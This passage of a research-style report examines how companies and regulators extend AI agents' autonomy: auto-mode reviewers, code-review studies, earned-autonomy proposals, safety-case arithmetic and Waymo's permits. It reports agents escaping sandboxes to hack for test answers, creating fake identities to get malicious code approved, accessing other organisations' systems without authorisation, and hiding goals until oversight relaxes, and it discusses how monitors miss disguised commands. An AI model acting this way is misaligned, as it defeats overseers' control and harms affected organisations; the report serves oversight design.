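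The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through professional networks and social media, and nobody observed their behaviour. Nearly half said they read permission requests carefully. They may do so, but Anthropic's testers showed that people can approve many dangerous commands when asked for permission.

### What three customers allowed

In August, Vorwerck interviewed staff at Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health for an Anthropic publicity article about what companies did once they had automated review. All the staff interviewed were pleased with auto mode. Because the article was publicity, it was unlikely to include a customer that had tried auto mode and gone back to manual approval.

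| Company | What users leave to the agent | What users keep for themselves | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | Overnight experiments to improve its self-driving software | Reviews of colleagues' code | Engineers block the most dangerous commands |
| Gusto | Work across several code repositories, and daily notes compiled from company systems | Steps that touch production infrastructure | A proxy inspects agents' traffic to outside tools |
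| Garner Health | Researching, planning and writing code | Messages and emails to other people | Standard workflows and records of how staff use agents |

Zhou, at Nuro, wanted to stop approving commands before auto mode existed, so he started building a substitute. It sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode. Oversight made the extra autonomy acceptable to Nuro's security and legal staff, but it was not why Zhou wanted it.

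Garner Health gave Claude Code to all its employees in February, a month before auto mode was available, so auto mode's reviewer can't explain why so many people got an agent, though it may explain how long the agents now work alone. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering there, says the research-heavy stages of the company's process weren't possible before auto mode. He also says it would be very dangerous to let everyone build their own workflows without telemetry (automatic records of use). With telemetry and standard workflows, he says, "we have much more confidence." He is saying that oversight made the company more willing to rely on agents, although he has a successful project to describe.

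Martin Emde, who works on AI tools at Gusto, reports that about 10% of his team's session transcripts since mid-May included at least one action that auto mode refused. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but false alarms alone could account for it. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic reported at launch, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. To know whether the reviewer was making Gusto safer, the team would have to check how many of the refused actions were dangerous.

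All three companies combined the reviewer with other controls, and people at each company withheld some work from it. Zhou and Magnussen both want a person involved when the agent deals with colleagues. The computer science students in Pochampally and colleagues' study also wanted a person involved when an agent emails a professor.

### A target to double output

Management can also push for more automation, whether or not oversight has improved. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

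| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

Output barely changed when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. The study therefore treats the target as something that prompted people to adopt the tools, and does not estimate its direct effect. Developers had unlimited access to commercial coding tools, so a company that set the same target with a small budget might see much less growth.

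Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, and the company moved much of the reviewing to AI. The extra work came before the automated oversight. Automated review may then have allowed output to keep growing, since a shortage of reviewers would otherwise have slowed it. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also grew, the number of such pull requests rose about ninefold.

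Quality did not obviously suffer, as the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reversals. Reversals per pull request had therefore fallen by about a fifth (1.4/1.8 ≈ 0.78). A company that tracked only this rate would conclude that its changes had become safer, even though it had to undo more of them. Reversals are a crude measure that misses security flaws and outages, and the figures can't separate the effect of automated review from that of AI coding.

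The study measured code review but did not record which permissions the agents had. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the public code of 224 organisations, where human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased. The typical gap in human review between AI-written and other pull requests was about 8 percentage points, but it disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor. Among developers they class as fleet operators, the share of pull requests that received human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

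### What security agencies recommend

Government advice is more cautious than what many companies report doing. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on adopting agents. In its summary of the main recommendations, CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, advises against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. The full guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), also advises companies to consider simplifying or dropping a low-value process instead of giving it to an agent.

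The Australian agency returned to the subject in July. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, it recommended increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. Under this advice, wider permissions are the intended result of better oversight. But confidence can grow without assurance, as it had for most of the leaders in Cequence's survey.

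### After agents overstepped

If companies base permissions on how well they can control their agents, they should withdraw some permissions after a failure. Failures are common by companies' own accounts. TechInformed reports that 65% of the 202 respondents in the EMA survey for Cequence had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access. This measurably affected the organisation for 29% of respondents, while another 36% caught the problem in time. Yet SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a survey in which only 2.5% of organisations had paused deployment over risk or governance concerns. Others may have narrowed an agent's permissions without pausing deployment, which neither figure would show.

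Agents can overstep without bypassing a technical limit. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The user couldn't tell whether this complied with the refusals. A narrower permission would have prevented the first problem, but the Codex user needed a better record of what the agent was doing.

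The most serious recent incidents happened while AI developers and evaluators were testing models. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several from July and August. OpenAI put two models in an isolated sandbox for a cybersecurity test. The models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find the test's answers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the answers to its test through an internet connection its testers had left open by mistake. In both tests, models had more access than anyone had chosen to give them, so a record of their official permissions would have understated what they could reach.

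AISI paused its riskiest tests because an agent running on an Anthropic model created fake online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. In response, AISI improved oversight and reduced permissions at the same time. Doing both causes some delay for a testing institute, but would be more disruptive for a company whose daily work depends on agents.

The sequence was different at Anthropic, which on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. One had gone unnoticed for months, so it could not have prompted restrictions during that time. Two weeks after the disclosure, Anthropic still expanded autonomy in another product by making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. The two decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the incidents did not involve ordinary coding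 sessions and Anthropic had separate tests of auto mode's reviewer.

On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate responded to an agent incident by advising individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions. Under Anthropic's new default, which took effect three days later, people no longer give most of those approvals.

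## Proposed rules for granting autonomy on evidence

Several proposals fall between the Australian advice and Anthropic's default. An agent starts under close review and gets more autonomy only after it meets stated conditions, much as airlines earned longer ocean routes. The proposals differ on what the agent has to show, who decides, and what would cause it to lose autonomy.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

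Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to certify how autonomous an agent may be. A developer would give the certifier a working copy of its agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent acts at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier could be a government body such as AISI, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The certifier would run its own private tests, starting with no user help and adding help until the agent reached a required score. The amount of help needed would determine the level. A change to the agent's model, tools or surroundings could void the certificate, though a minor update could qualify for faster renewal. The certificate would show how much an agent does alone, but not whether it is safe to let the agent do so.

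Zheng and colleagues leave the decision about autonomy to the organisation that uses the agent, which should grant no more than it is prepared to answer for. They describe two working systems that have less autonomy than they could handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, and a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The organisation can move a system up or down a level without reassessing its capability, but their procedure sets no error rate at which it must do so.

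*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes promoting an agent one skill at a time. The agent first watches a person work, then produces drafts that a person reviews, and finally works independently. To move up from drafting, it must need fewer corrections than it did three batches earlier, its correction rate must be low, and a person must authorise the promotion on the record. The software demotes a skill without anyone's approval as soon as corrections become too frequent or requests too unfamiliar. Taken literally, the first condition would hold back an agent that never needed correcting, because its correction rate could not fall. A low rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors.

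Evidence can stop being relevant when conditions change, even if it remains true. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests in normal markets. If markets become chaotic, those tests no longer justify letting it trade alone, even though the agent is the same. Shajari's system links permissions to the evidence behind them, narrows them when the evidence stops applying and can restore them later. Every approved order also carries a version number that goes out of date when the agent's authority changes, and the system rejects orders with an old number, even if they are already on their way.

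| Proposal | Evidence required | Who grants autonomy | What withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The developer's autonomy case and the certifier's private tests | An outside certifier | A change of model, tools or environment |
| Zheng and colleagues | A review of capability, impact and reversibility | The organisation that answers for the agent | The organisation's judgement |
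| Weber and Taneja | A low and falling correction rate for one skill | A person, on the record | Software, when corrections or unfamiliar requests increase |
| Shajari | Tests that are valid and fit current conditions | Software that applies the owner's policy, up to a limit the owner sets | Software, when the evidence stops applying |

Some proposals would let an agent start work without a person's approval. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent that passes 95% of its simulated tests goes straight into use, and a person has to approve it only if it scores between 80% and 95%. An agent that fails one test in twenty could therefore be deployed without anyone accepting that failure rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) instead proposes recording each increase in autonomy under the name of the person who made it. Under that rule, if a vendor's new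 default gave a company's coding agents more autonomy, the company would have to name someone who had agreed to the change.

### A refund agent's record

Suppose a retailer has an agent that drafts 100 refunds a day, and a clerk approves each one. The retailer wants to let the agent issue refunds itself if no more than one in 1,000 is wrong.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, work out how long a record this takes. If each refund has a chance ε of being wrong, the chance of N correct refunds in a row is (1 − ε)^N. The retailer needs N to be large enough that an agent with the highest acceptable error rate would have only a 5% chance of a perfect record:

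N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

| Highest acceptable error rate | Correct refunds needed in a row | Working days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Less than 1 |
| 2% | 149 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 |

A rule of ten correct refunds, by contrast, could not rule out an error rate of 25.9%.

A very good agent can still fail this test. An agent that averages one mistake per 10,000 refunds, a tenth of the rate the retailer allows, has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 2,995 refunds. Taneja and Weber's rule would then restart the count. But if the retailer keeps restarting, even an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% will eventually pass, after about 19,000 refunds on average, so the 95% confidence no longer holds. The retailer would do better to decide in advance to examine 4,742 refunds and allow one mistake. That gives the same confidence, and the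 better agent would pass 92% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the clerk notices every mistake. If the clerk catches only half of them, the retailer needs 5,990 refunds with no mistakes found. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the retailer needs about 22,000. The retailer should therefore slip some wrong refunds into the clerk's queue to find out how many the clerk catches.

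Other proposals set thresholds that the evidence they require could not confirm. *ARC* (2026), a framework for robots, would promote a robot after 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. But even a robot that needed no interventions in those 400 hours could have a true rate as high as 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit, at the same 95% confidence. *ARC* does present its numbers as unvalidated proposals.

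### Its limit, and how it loses it

The agent's record consists mostly of small, ordinary refunds, so its new permission should cover the same kind. The retailer might let it issue refunds of up to $50 each and $2,500 a day, only to the card that paid for the order. The agent would keep drafting larger refunds for the clerk. If it is wrong once in 1,000 refunds, it will make a mistake about every ten working days, and each mistake will cost at most $50. If an attacker takes control of it, the retailer could lose $2,500 in a day. Without the daily limit, the attacker could get around the $50 limit by issuing thousands of small refunds.

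The retailer has already accepted one wrong refund every two weeks, so a single mistake is a poor reason to demote this agent. The retailer could instead send it back to drafting after four mistakes in a batch of 1,000 checked refunds. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 2% chance of reaching four, while one that has deteriorated to 1% has a 99% chance. But this rule requires someone to check refunds that the agent has already issued. If the clerk checks one in ten, a batch takes 100 working days, and a worse agent could issue thousands of refunds before being demoted.

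Some events should therefore end the permission immediately, such as an attempt to pay a different account, a switch to a new model or a change in the retailer's refund policy. Following Shajari, the retailer would also recheck any refunds the agent had approved but the bank had not yet paid. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, adds that a company should act when its reviewers have more warnings than they can read, because unread warnings provide no monitoring. It also puts an expiry date on permission to deploy, so someone must renew it even if nothing has gone wrong.

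### Why a good record may not carry over

Now suppose the retailer wants the agent to issue refunds of $2,000. Thousands of correct $20 refunds are weak evidence that it can handle these, because large refunds attract more determined fraudsters and may involve unusual contracts. The retailer can't easily build up a separate record either, because if it gets one such request per working day, 2,995 of them will take about 12 years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts that for some actions, a company's own record can never justify wider autonomy, even if it is spotless. Taneja and Weber's software sorts actions into 33 kinds and permanently rules out 13 of them, including destructive commands and changes to access rights.

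Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent able to choose its tasks could build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk ones.

The record is least informative if the agent behaves well to gain authority. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models a player that cooperates until its partner stops monitoring it and then betrays the partner, and compares this with an AI system that hides its real goals until oversight relaxes. A longer record does not help, because the formula assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same before and after promotion, and this agent would issue 2,995 or even 3 million perfect refunds and then change its behavior once promoted. In the model, players who relaxed their monitoring as trust grew still did well against players who exploited them. That is somewhat reassuring for a retailer that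 can absorb a few bad refunds, but much less so for one that could lose its whole customer database the first time the agent betrays it.

No evidence suggests that refund agents plan this far ahead. But the clerk's presence can distort the record even if the agent plans nothing, since fraudsters may try harder once they learn that nobody is checking. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that the record measures how often the agent fails under review, while the company needs to know how often it will fail without review. They know of no way to get the second figure from the record alone.

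An update can also turn a tested agent into an untested one. Since the refund agent takes 30 working days to qualify, a retailer that changes the agent's model every three months would have it on probation nearly half the time. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) suggests replaying the same tasks with the old and new versions, and automatically demoting the agent if the new one does worse. The retailer could rerun old refund requests overnight, since it already knows the right answers. This would catch a model that had become careless, but not one that handled a new kind of fraud badly.

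A trial run on real cases can narrow the gap between low and high stakes. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse satellite images after disasters, includes a "shadow" stage in which the agent works on live events but nobody releases its results. The refund agent could likewise decide on every $2,000 request while staff made the real decision separately. That would produce evidence about large refunds at no risk, but only from one case a day. An agent that knew it was on trial could also behave differently because of it.

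### A ceiling that the record cannot raise

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, accept that a record can't guarantee good behaviour, and so limit what it can earn. When users authorise an agent, they set a ceiling, B, on everything it may do under that authorisation. Evidence can change the permissions the agent has at any time, P, but only within the ceiling:

P = P_proposed ∩ B

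The agent gets only the permissions that are both in the proposal and within the ceiling. The retailer could start its agent at $50 per refund and set the ceiling at $200 per refund and $5,000 a day. After a good record, the agent's limit might rise from $50 to $200 per refund. If the software then proposed $500, the agent would still get $200, because only a new authorisation from the retailer can change the ceiling.

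The users also list the changes that can be made without suspending the authorisation. Any other change, such as a switch to another company's model, suspends it even if every refund is still under $200. An authorisation may also become insufficient when only the agent's task changes. For example, a coding agent that moves from testing software to releasing it has the same model and tools, but its mistakes now reach customers.

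The ceiling answers the objection about scheming without requiring anyone to detect it. An agent that had behaved perfectly for a year to win the retailer's trust could still take no more than $5,000 a day. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's effects stay under the ceiling if every relevant action passes through an outside monitor, the monitor's description of each action covers all its effects, the agent can't tamper with the monitor, and any helpers the agent uses are under a ceiling too.

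Those conditions are hard to meet for a coding agent. When Taneja and Weber disguised dangerous commands in eight different ways, their software detected 52% of the commands on average. It detected none of those that downloaded a program in one step and ran it in another. An agent with access to the command line could also edit the settings that switch the software on. A refund ceiling is easier to enforce, because the retailer can put it in a payment system that the agent cannot change.

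Zhang and Zhang do not object to earned autonomy below the ceiling. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework*, for example, agents advance from "Intern" to "Principal" as they prove themselves. This is compatible with a fixed ceiling if even a Principal's permissions stay below it. But an agent may produce some of the evidence for its own promotion, such as by passing tests it wrote. An agent promoted on such evidence may be more reliable on average, but the retailer can count only on the ceiling against an attacker.

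The user decides how high to set the ceiling, so the agent's record may still influence it. After a good year, a manager may well issue a new authorisation with a ceiling of $2,000 because of that record. To prevent this, the retailer would have to base the ceiling on the largest loss it could bear if the agent did its worst, which is close to Zheng and colleagues' question about what an organisation will answer for. A better monitor would then justify a higher ceiling only if it reduced the loss the agent could cause, for instance by reliably stopping a hijacked agent within an hour instead of a day.

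### What has been tried

Zheng and colleagues' procedure is in use for at least the two systems they describe, but they do not report whether it prevented any harm. Certification of agents has also begun under a scheme called AIUC-1, for which BSI, the British standards body, audits companies' operational controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the scheme's coverage includes data leaks, security testing and human review. Feng and colleagues' certificate, which has only been proposed, would instead state the most autonomy an agent may have.

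The other proposals have had partial tests. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and had a model score the answers, so it tested the quality of the agent's work, not the rules for promotion or demotion. In a later experiment with their software, an agent was given 53 sets of instructions. While following 23 of them, it tried a kind of action that stays forbidden however good its record is, and the software stopped it every time. This is good evidence that the software can block actions, but the experiment did not test when to lift a block. Shajari's prototype narrowed and restored a trading agent's authority and rejected outdated orders, all with a simulated broker. Zhang and Zhang's ceiling is a mathematical model, and they have not measured how often it would suspend useful agents or how often users would have to reauthorise them.

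If companies adopted the stricter proposals now, many agents might lose autonomy. Khan and Kumar K S studied 45 sessions in which one developer worked with coding agents. Of the tasks that agents marked as complete after editing files, only 42.2% had any check between the edit and the claim, even counting checks that failed. They propose requiring at least 95% before several agents can build on each other's work. *Trust Before Autonomy* reports that no disaster-response agent has formally passed even the first of the paper's proposed stages, because no existing benchmark measures everything that stage requires.

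## How a safety case should count wider use

Rules for granting autonomy set the conditions for giving an individual agent more freedom. A company can follow them and still cause more harm than before, because it may run ten times as many agents once they have that freedom. A safety case therefore has to cover how much people use the agents, and for what, as well as how well each one behaves.

### The calculation

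For a period such as a month,

expected harm = number of actions × share that are dangerous × miss rate × average harm

where average harm is the damage done, on average, by a dangerous action that nobody stops. The net risk ratio is the expected harm after a change divided by the expected harm before it. If the change is a better reviewer, along with whatever people do in response, this becomes

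net risk ratio = growth in exposure ÷ reduction in the miss rate

Growth in exposure is the growth in the number of actions multiplied by the growth in average harm. If the new tasks are riskier, it is also multiplied by the growth in the share of actions that are dangerous. A ratio of new risk to old risk below 1 means risk has fallen, and a ratio of 1 means wider use has cancelled the gain from better oversight.

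In Anthropic's tester study, the automated reviewer cut the miss rate from 86.4% to 11%, so exposure would have to grow about 7.9-fold to cancel the gain. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical company whose agents take 100,000 actions a month, one in 10,000 of them dangerous. The 25% increase is Anthropic's figure for how many more pull requests auto mode users make, and the tenfold increase in stakes is hypothetical.

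| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that get through | Average harm | Expected harm per month | Net risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People approve each action | 8.64 | $1,000 | $8,640 | |
| Automated reviewer, same work | 1.10 | $1,000 | $1,100 | 0.13 |
| Automated reviewer, 25% more work | 1.38 | $1,000 | $1,375 | 0.16 |
| Automated reviewer, same amount of work on tasks with ten times the stakes | 1.10 | $10,000 | $11,000 | 1.27 |

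If a company gives its agents a quarter more work of the same kind, it loses very little of the gain from better oversight. If it instead moves them to tasks whose failures do ten times as much damage, it ends up worse off than when people approved everything, even though the agents take no more actions.

Few companies would move all their work at once. If the stakes were ten times higher where the work moved, this company would have to move 76% of its work to cancel the gain from better oversight. If they were a hundred times higher, 7% would be enough. A company that counts only actions or pull requests could easily miss a change that small, so it also needs to record which systems its agents work on and how much damage they could do there.

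If use would have risen by 10% anyway, the ratio that measures the reviewer's own effect is 0.14 instead of 0.16. But the company still has to show that the total harm from its agents' work is acceptable, regardless of why people gave them more work.

### Where the formula breaks down

The average of past losses is a poor guide to harm that is rare but enormous. Suppose a missed action usually costs $1,000 but one in 100,000 costs $1 billion. The true average is about $11,000. A company that has had 1,000 misses has a 99% chance of never having had a $1 billion one, so it would probably put the average at $1,000 and underestimate its expected harm by a factor of 11. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework for arguing that advanced AI is safe, calls the inputs that cause such failures black swans. They may be too rare to come up in testing but common enough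 to come up in use.

Extreme harms therefore need a separate claim about the chance that even one occurs. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%, and they want lower thresholds for worse catastrophes. If each action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, a million actions a year carry a total risk of about 0.1%. Doubling the number of actions raises the risk to about 0.2%, which is over the threshold even though each action is as safe as before.

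Nobody could establish such a low rate by testing. A company would need about 3 billion actions without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the same difficulty with self-driving cars. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than the average American driver.

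Experts' assessments can also be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. AISI wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for risks such as losing control of much more advanced models. To protect itself against the worst harms, a company will usually do better to put them out of the agent's reach with a fixed limit on its permissions than to estimate their odds.

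The formula also leaves out the effect that changing one factor can have on another. Suppose an agent attempts 90 obvious and 10 subtle dangerous actions a month, and its reviewer misses 2% of the obvious ones and 90% of the subtle ones. About 11 of the 100 get through. The company then switches to a better model that attempts only the 10 subtle ones. With the old miss rate of 11%, the formula gives about one getting through, but the reviewer actually misses nine. Bishop and colleagues make a similar point about cars, that nobody can measure a safety monitor's effectiveness without reference to the particular vehicle it monitors.

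If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if the second misses 80% of what gets past the first, 8% get past both, so the company should test the two together on the same cases.

A miss rate measured on old tasks may not hold for new ones, just as the tests of Shajari's trading agent stopped applying once markets became chaotic. Suppose the invented company moves a tenth of its work to tasks with ten times the stakes. If the reviewer still misses 11% of dangerous actions on the new tasks, the company's net risk ratio is 0.24, but if it misses half of them, the ratio is 0.69.

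More users can increase both the number of dangerous actions and the share that get through, even on the old tasks. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may together put more effort into getting round a system's safeguards than its evaluators did.

### How Waymo adds roads, cities and weather

Operators of self-driving cars have to justify wider use whenever they enter a new city or drive in worse weather. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, maps the area where its taxis may drive with nobody at the wheel and lists the conditions in which they may do so. The conditions include all road types, speed limits and times of day, and all rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo validates its system before starting driverless service in a new area, and must send the Commission an updated safety plan if a change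 in its operations materially affects the old one.

A company with permission to expand need not do so at once. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the Commission approved a much larger territory in August and that Waymo said it would enter it gradually. Waymo also validates its driving system separately for new weather. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes preparations for snow, which follow the approach it used for rain, fog and freezing temperatures.

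Waymo limits how much its cars drive as well as where. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company approves new software for a particular vehicle, set of conditions, group of cities and fleet size. Managers set a maximum mileage for the fleet, divide it among the cities and release the software in stages. They limit mileage because even a small risk per mile adds up over many miles. A safety case for AI agents could use the same method, limiting the total number of actions instead of miles.

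After the release, the company checks whether the cars perform as well as it assumed when it approved them, a practice that *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described. A safety board weighs twelve criteria, some of them numerical, instead of using a formula, because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources. Their paper includes no targets, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict the procedure is. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to build the case for deployment.

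Waymo's trouble on freeways shows how a good overall record can hide a failure in one condition. In May 2026, the company paused freeway service after several taxis drove into sections closed for construction. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that the taxis were returning by late July. On 5 November, three of the taxis entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic.

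California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The department cited Waymo's cars repeatedly entering construction zones despite corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but its taxis still run on ordinary streets. The department wants proof that the system can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

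None of this contradicts Waymo's crash record. The company reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and nobody was hurt in the Burlingame closure. But an average over all driverless miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle freeway construction zones, and Waymo said in its January filing that its published comparison with human drivers covered surface streets. The filing listed freeways among the permitted conditions and had no separate entry for construction zones, so the cars seem to have failed in conditions that Waymo's limits allowed.

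The regulator responded to one recurring kind of failure by withdrawing one permission. A company could do the same with an agent, for instance by revoking its permission to change databases while still letting it write code.

### Four ways to write the case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that people in safety-critical fields increasingly revise the case's argument and evidence as the system changes. A company that does this can count wider use in at least four ways.

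The simplest approach is to set fixed operating limits and require a new safety case before anyone exceeds them. The company needs test results from within the limits and a way to tell when use has gone beyond them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends stating the model version, setting and capabilities for which a case holds, along with the events that require a reassessment, such as a model update or a change in the scope of deployment.

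The company should also list what it takes for granted. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case for a coding agent, in which the company vouches for the agent as configured but not for the Gemini model it runs on. An update to that model could undermine the case without changing anything the company vouches for.

A company can get around fixed limits by setting them so broadly that they cover any use, or by expanding in steps too small to trigger a review. If a review is required only when use grows by at least 25% in a month, a company whose use grows by 20% a month will have about six times as much use after ten months without a review. The trigger should therefore be based on total growth since the last full review.

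Limits on an agent's permissions leave a gap if they don't also cover how much the agent is used. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes rerunning checks on a schedule and after any change to an agent's model, tools or permissions. These checks are meant to catch an agent that has stopped working properly, so they could miss one that still works properly but is being used ten times as much.

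A company could instead cap its total expected harm and let use grow as long as the total stays under the cap. In the earlier example, each action reviewed by the monitor has an expected harm of 1.1 cents, so a cap of $5,000 a month would allow about 455,000 actions. Halving the monitor's miss rate would double that number. If the company always used its whole allowance, a better monitor would let it get more work done but would not reduce its total expected harm, much like the developer in Trammell's model who raises capability in proportion to safety work. That may be acceptable if the cap is low enough.

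This approach needs a current estimate of every factor in the formula, and low estimates allow more actions even if the risk isn't low. Anthropic's launch test of auto mode, for example, was compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. A company that used 9% would allow itself more than three times as many actions as one that used 30%. Requiring companies to use the top of the range would give them a reason to narrow it by running more tests. A company could also underestimate harm by not looking for it, so people outside the team that benefits from the agents should count the incidents.

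Another approach is to forecast how much use will grow and argue that the agents will be safe at that level. The forecast needs records of past growth, preferably including growth after earlier improvements in oversight. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much future operation an accident-free record can justify. Suppose an assessor is 92% confident from the start that a system has no dangerous faults, and wants 95% confidence that it will have no accidents. In the paper's most pessimistic calculation, a period without accidents justifies about five times as much further operation.

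For a fleet of constant size, one clean year therefore covers the next five years, until total mileage reaches six times its present level. If the fleet instead grows at a steady rate from zero, total mileage rises with the square of time and reaches six times its one-year level after √6, or about 2.45, years. One clean year then covers only the next 1.45 years.

Agents can spread much faster than cars. If total actions grew fivefold every six months, roughly as weekly users of Codex did in early 2026, they would reach six times their present level in less than seven months, no matter how long the clean record was. A company with that rate of growth would never have a record that covered the full year ahead.

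Bishop and colleagues' method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single accident destroys the confidence it provides. They consider it better suited to simple vehicles in controlled places than to cars on public roads. Few people would be 92% confident that a coding agent has no dangerous faults. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that still counts a system's safety record after the system changes, but only by assuming that the change was an improvement.

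The easiest way for a company to game a forecast is to make it too low, so that the risk looks small, and then treat the extra growth as a surprise. This is harder if the forecast also serves as a limit and the company publishes how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

Anthropic's argument for auto mode instead compares the reviewer with what an average user would do without it. This comparison needs evidence of how many users would bypass the checks, how carefully the others would approve actions, and how much each group would use the agent. Suppose a quarter of dangerous actions come from sessions in bypass mode, in line with the share of Claude Code sessions that start in it. If everyone else is as careless as the testers, about 90% of all dangerous actions would get through without the reviewer. If everyone else catches half of the dangerous actions in their own sessions, 62.5% of the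 total would get through. A reviewer that misses 11% reduces the risk per action by a factor of about 8 in the first case and 6 in the second.

A developer can make its reviewer look safer by choosing a careless user as the baseline. The developer also influences how careless users become, since it designs the prompts they get tired of. Anthropic reported that the share of users with very broad rules for running commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. As users' habits get worse, the same reviewer looks better. Even a fair comparison shows only that the reviewer is safer than the alternative, and both could be too dangerous.

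For most companies, fixed limits are probably the best basis for a safety case, because other people can check whether an agent has exceeded them. The limits should include a maximum number of actions, which the company can calculate from a cap on total harm. A forecast can help it decide when to hold the next review. The comparison with unmonitored use is a good reason to adopt a reviewer, but not to call the agent safe. The same applies to control-based safety cases, which argue that safeguards would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if an agent tried to cause them.

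### Does wider use fall outside the case?

A safety engineer might object that a safety case doesn't need to account for expanded use, because it applies only within its stated limits and going beyond them requires a new case.

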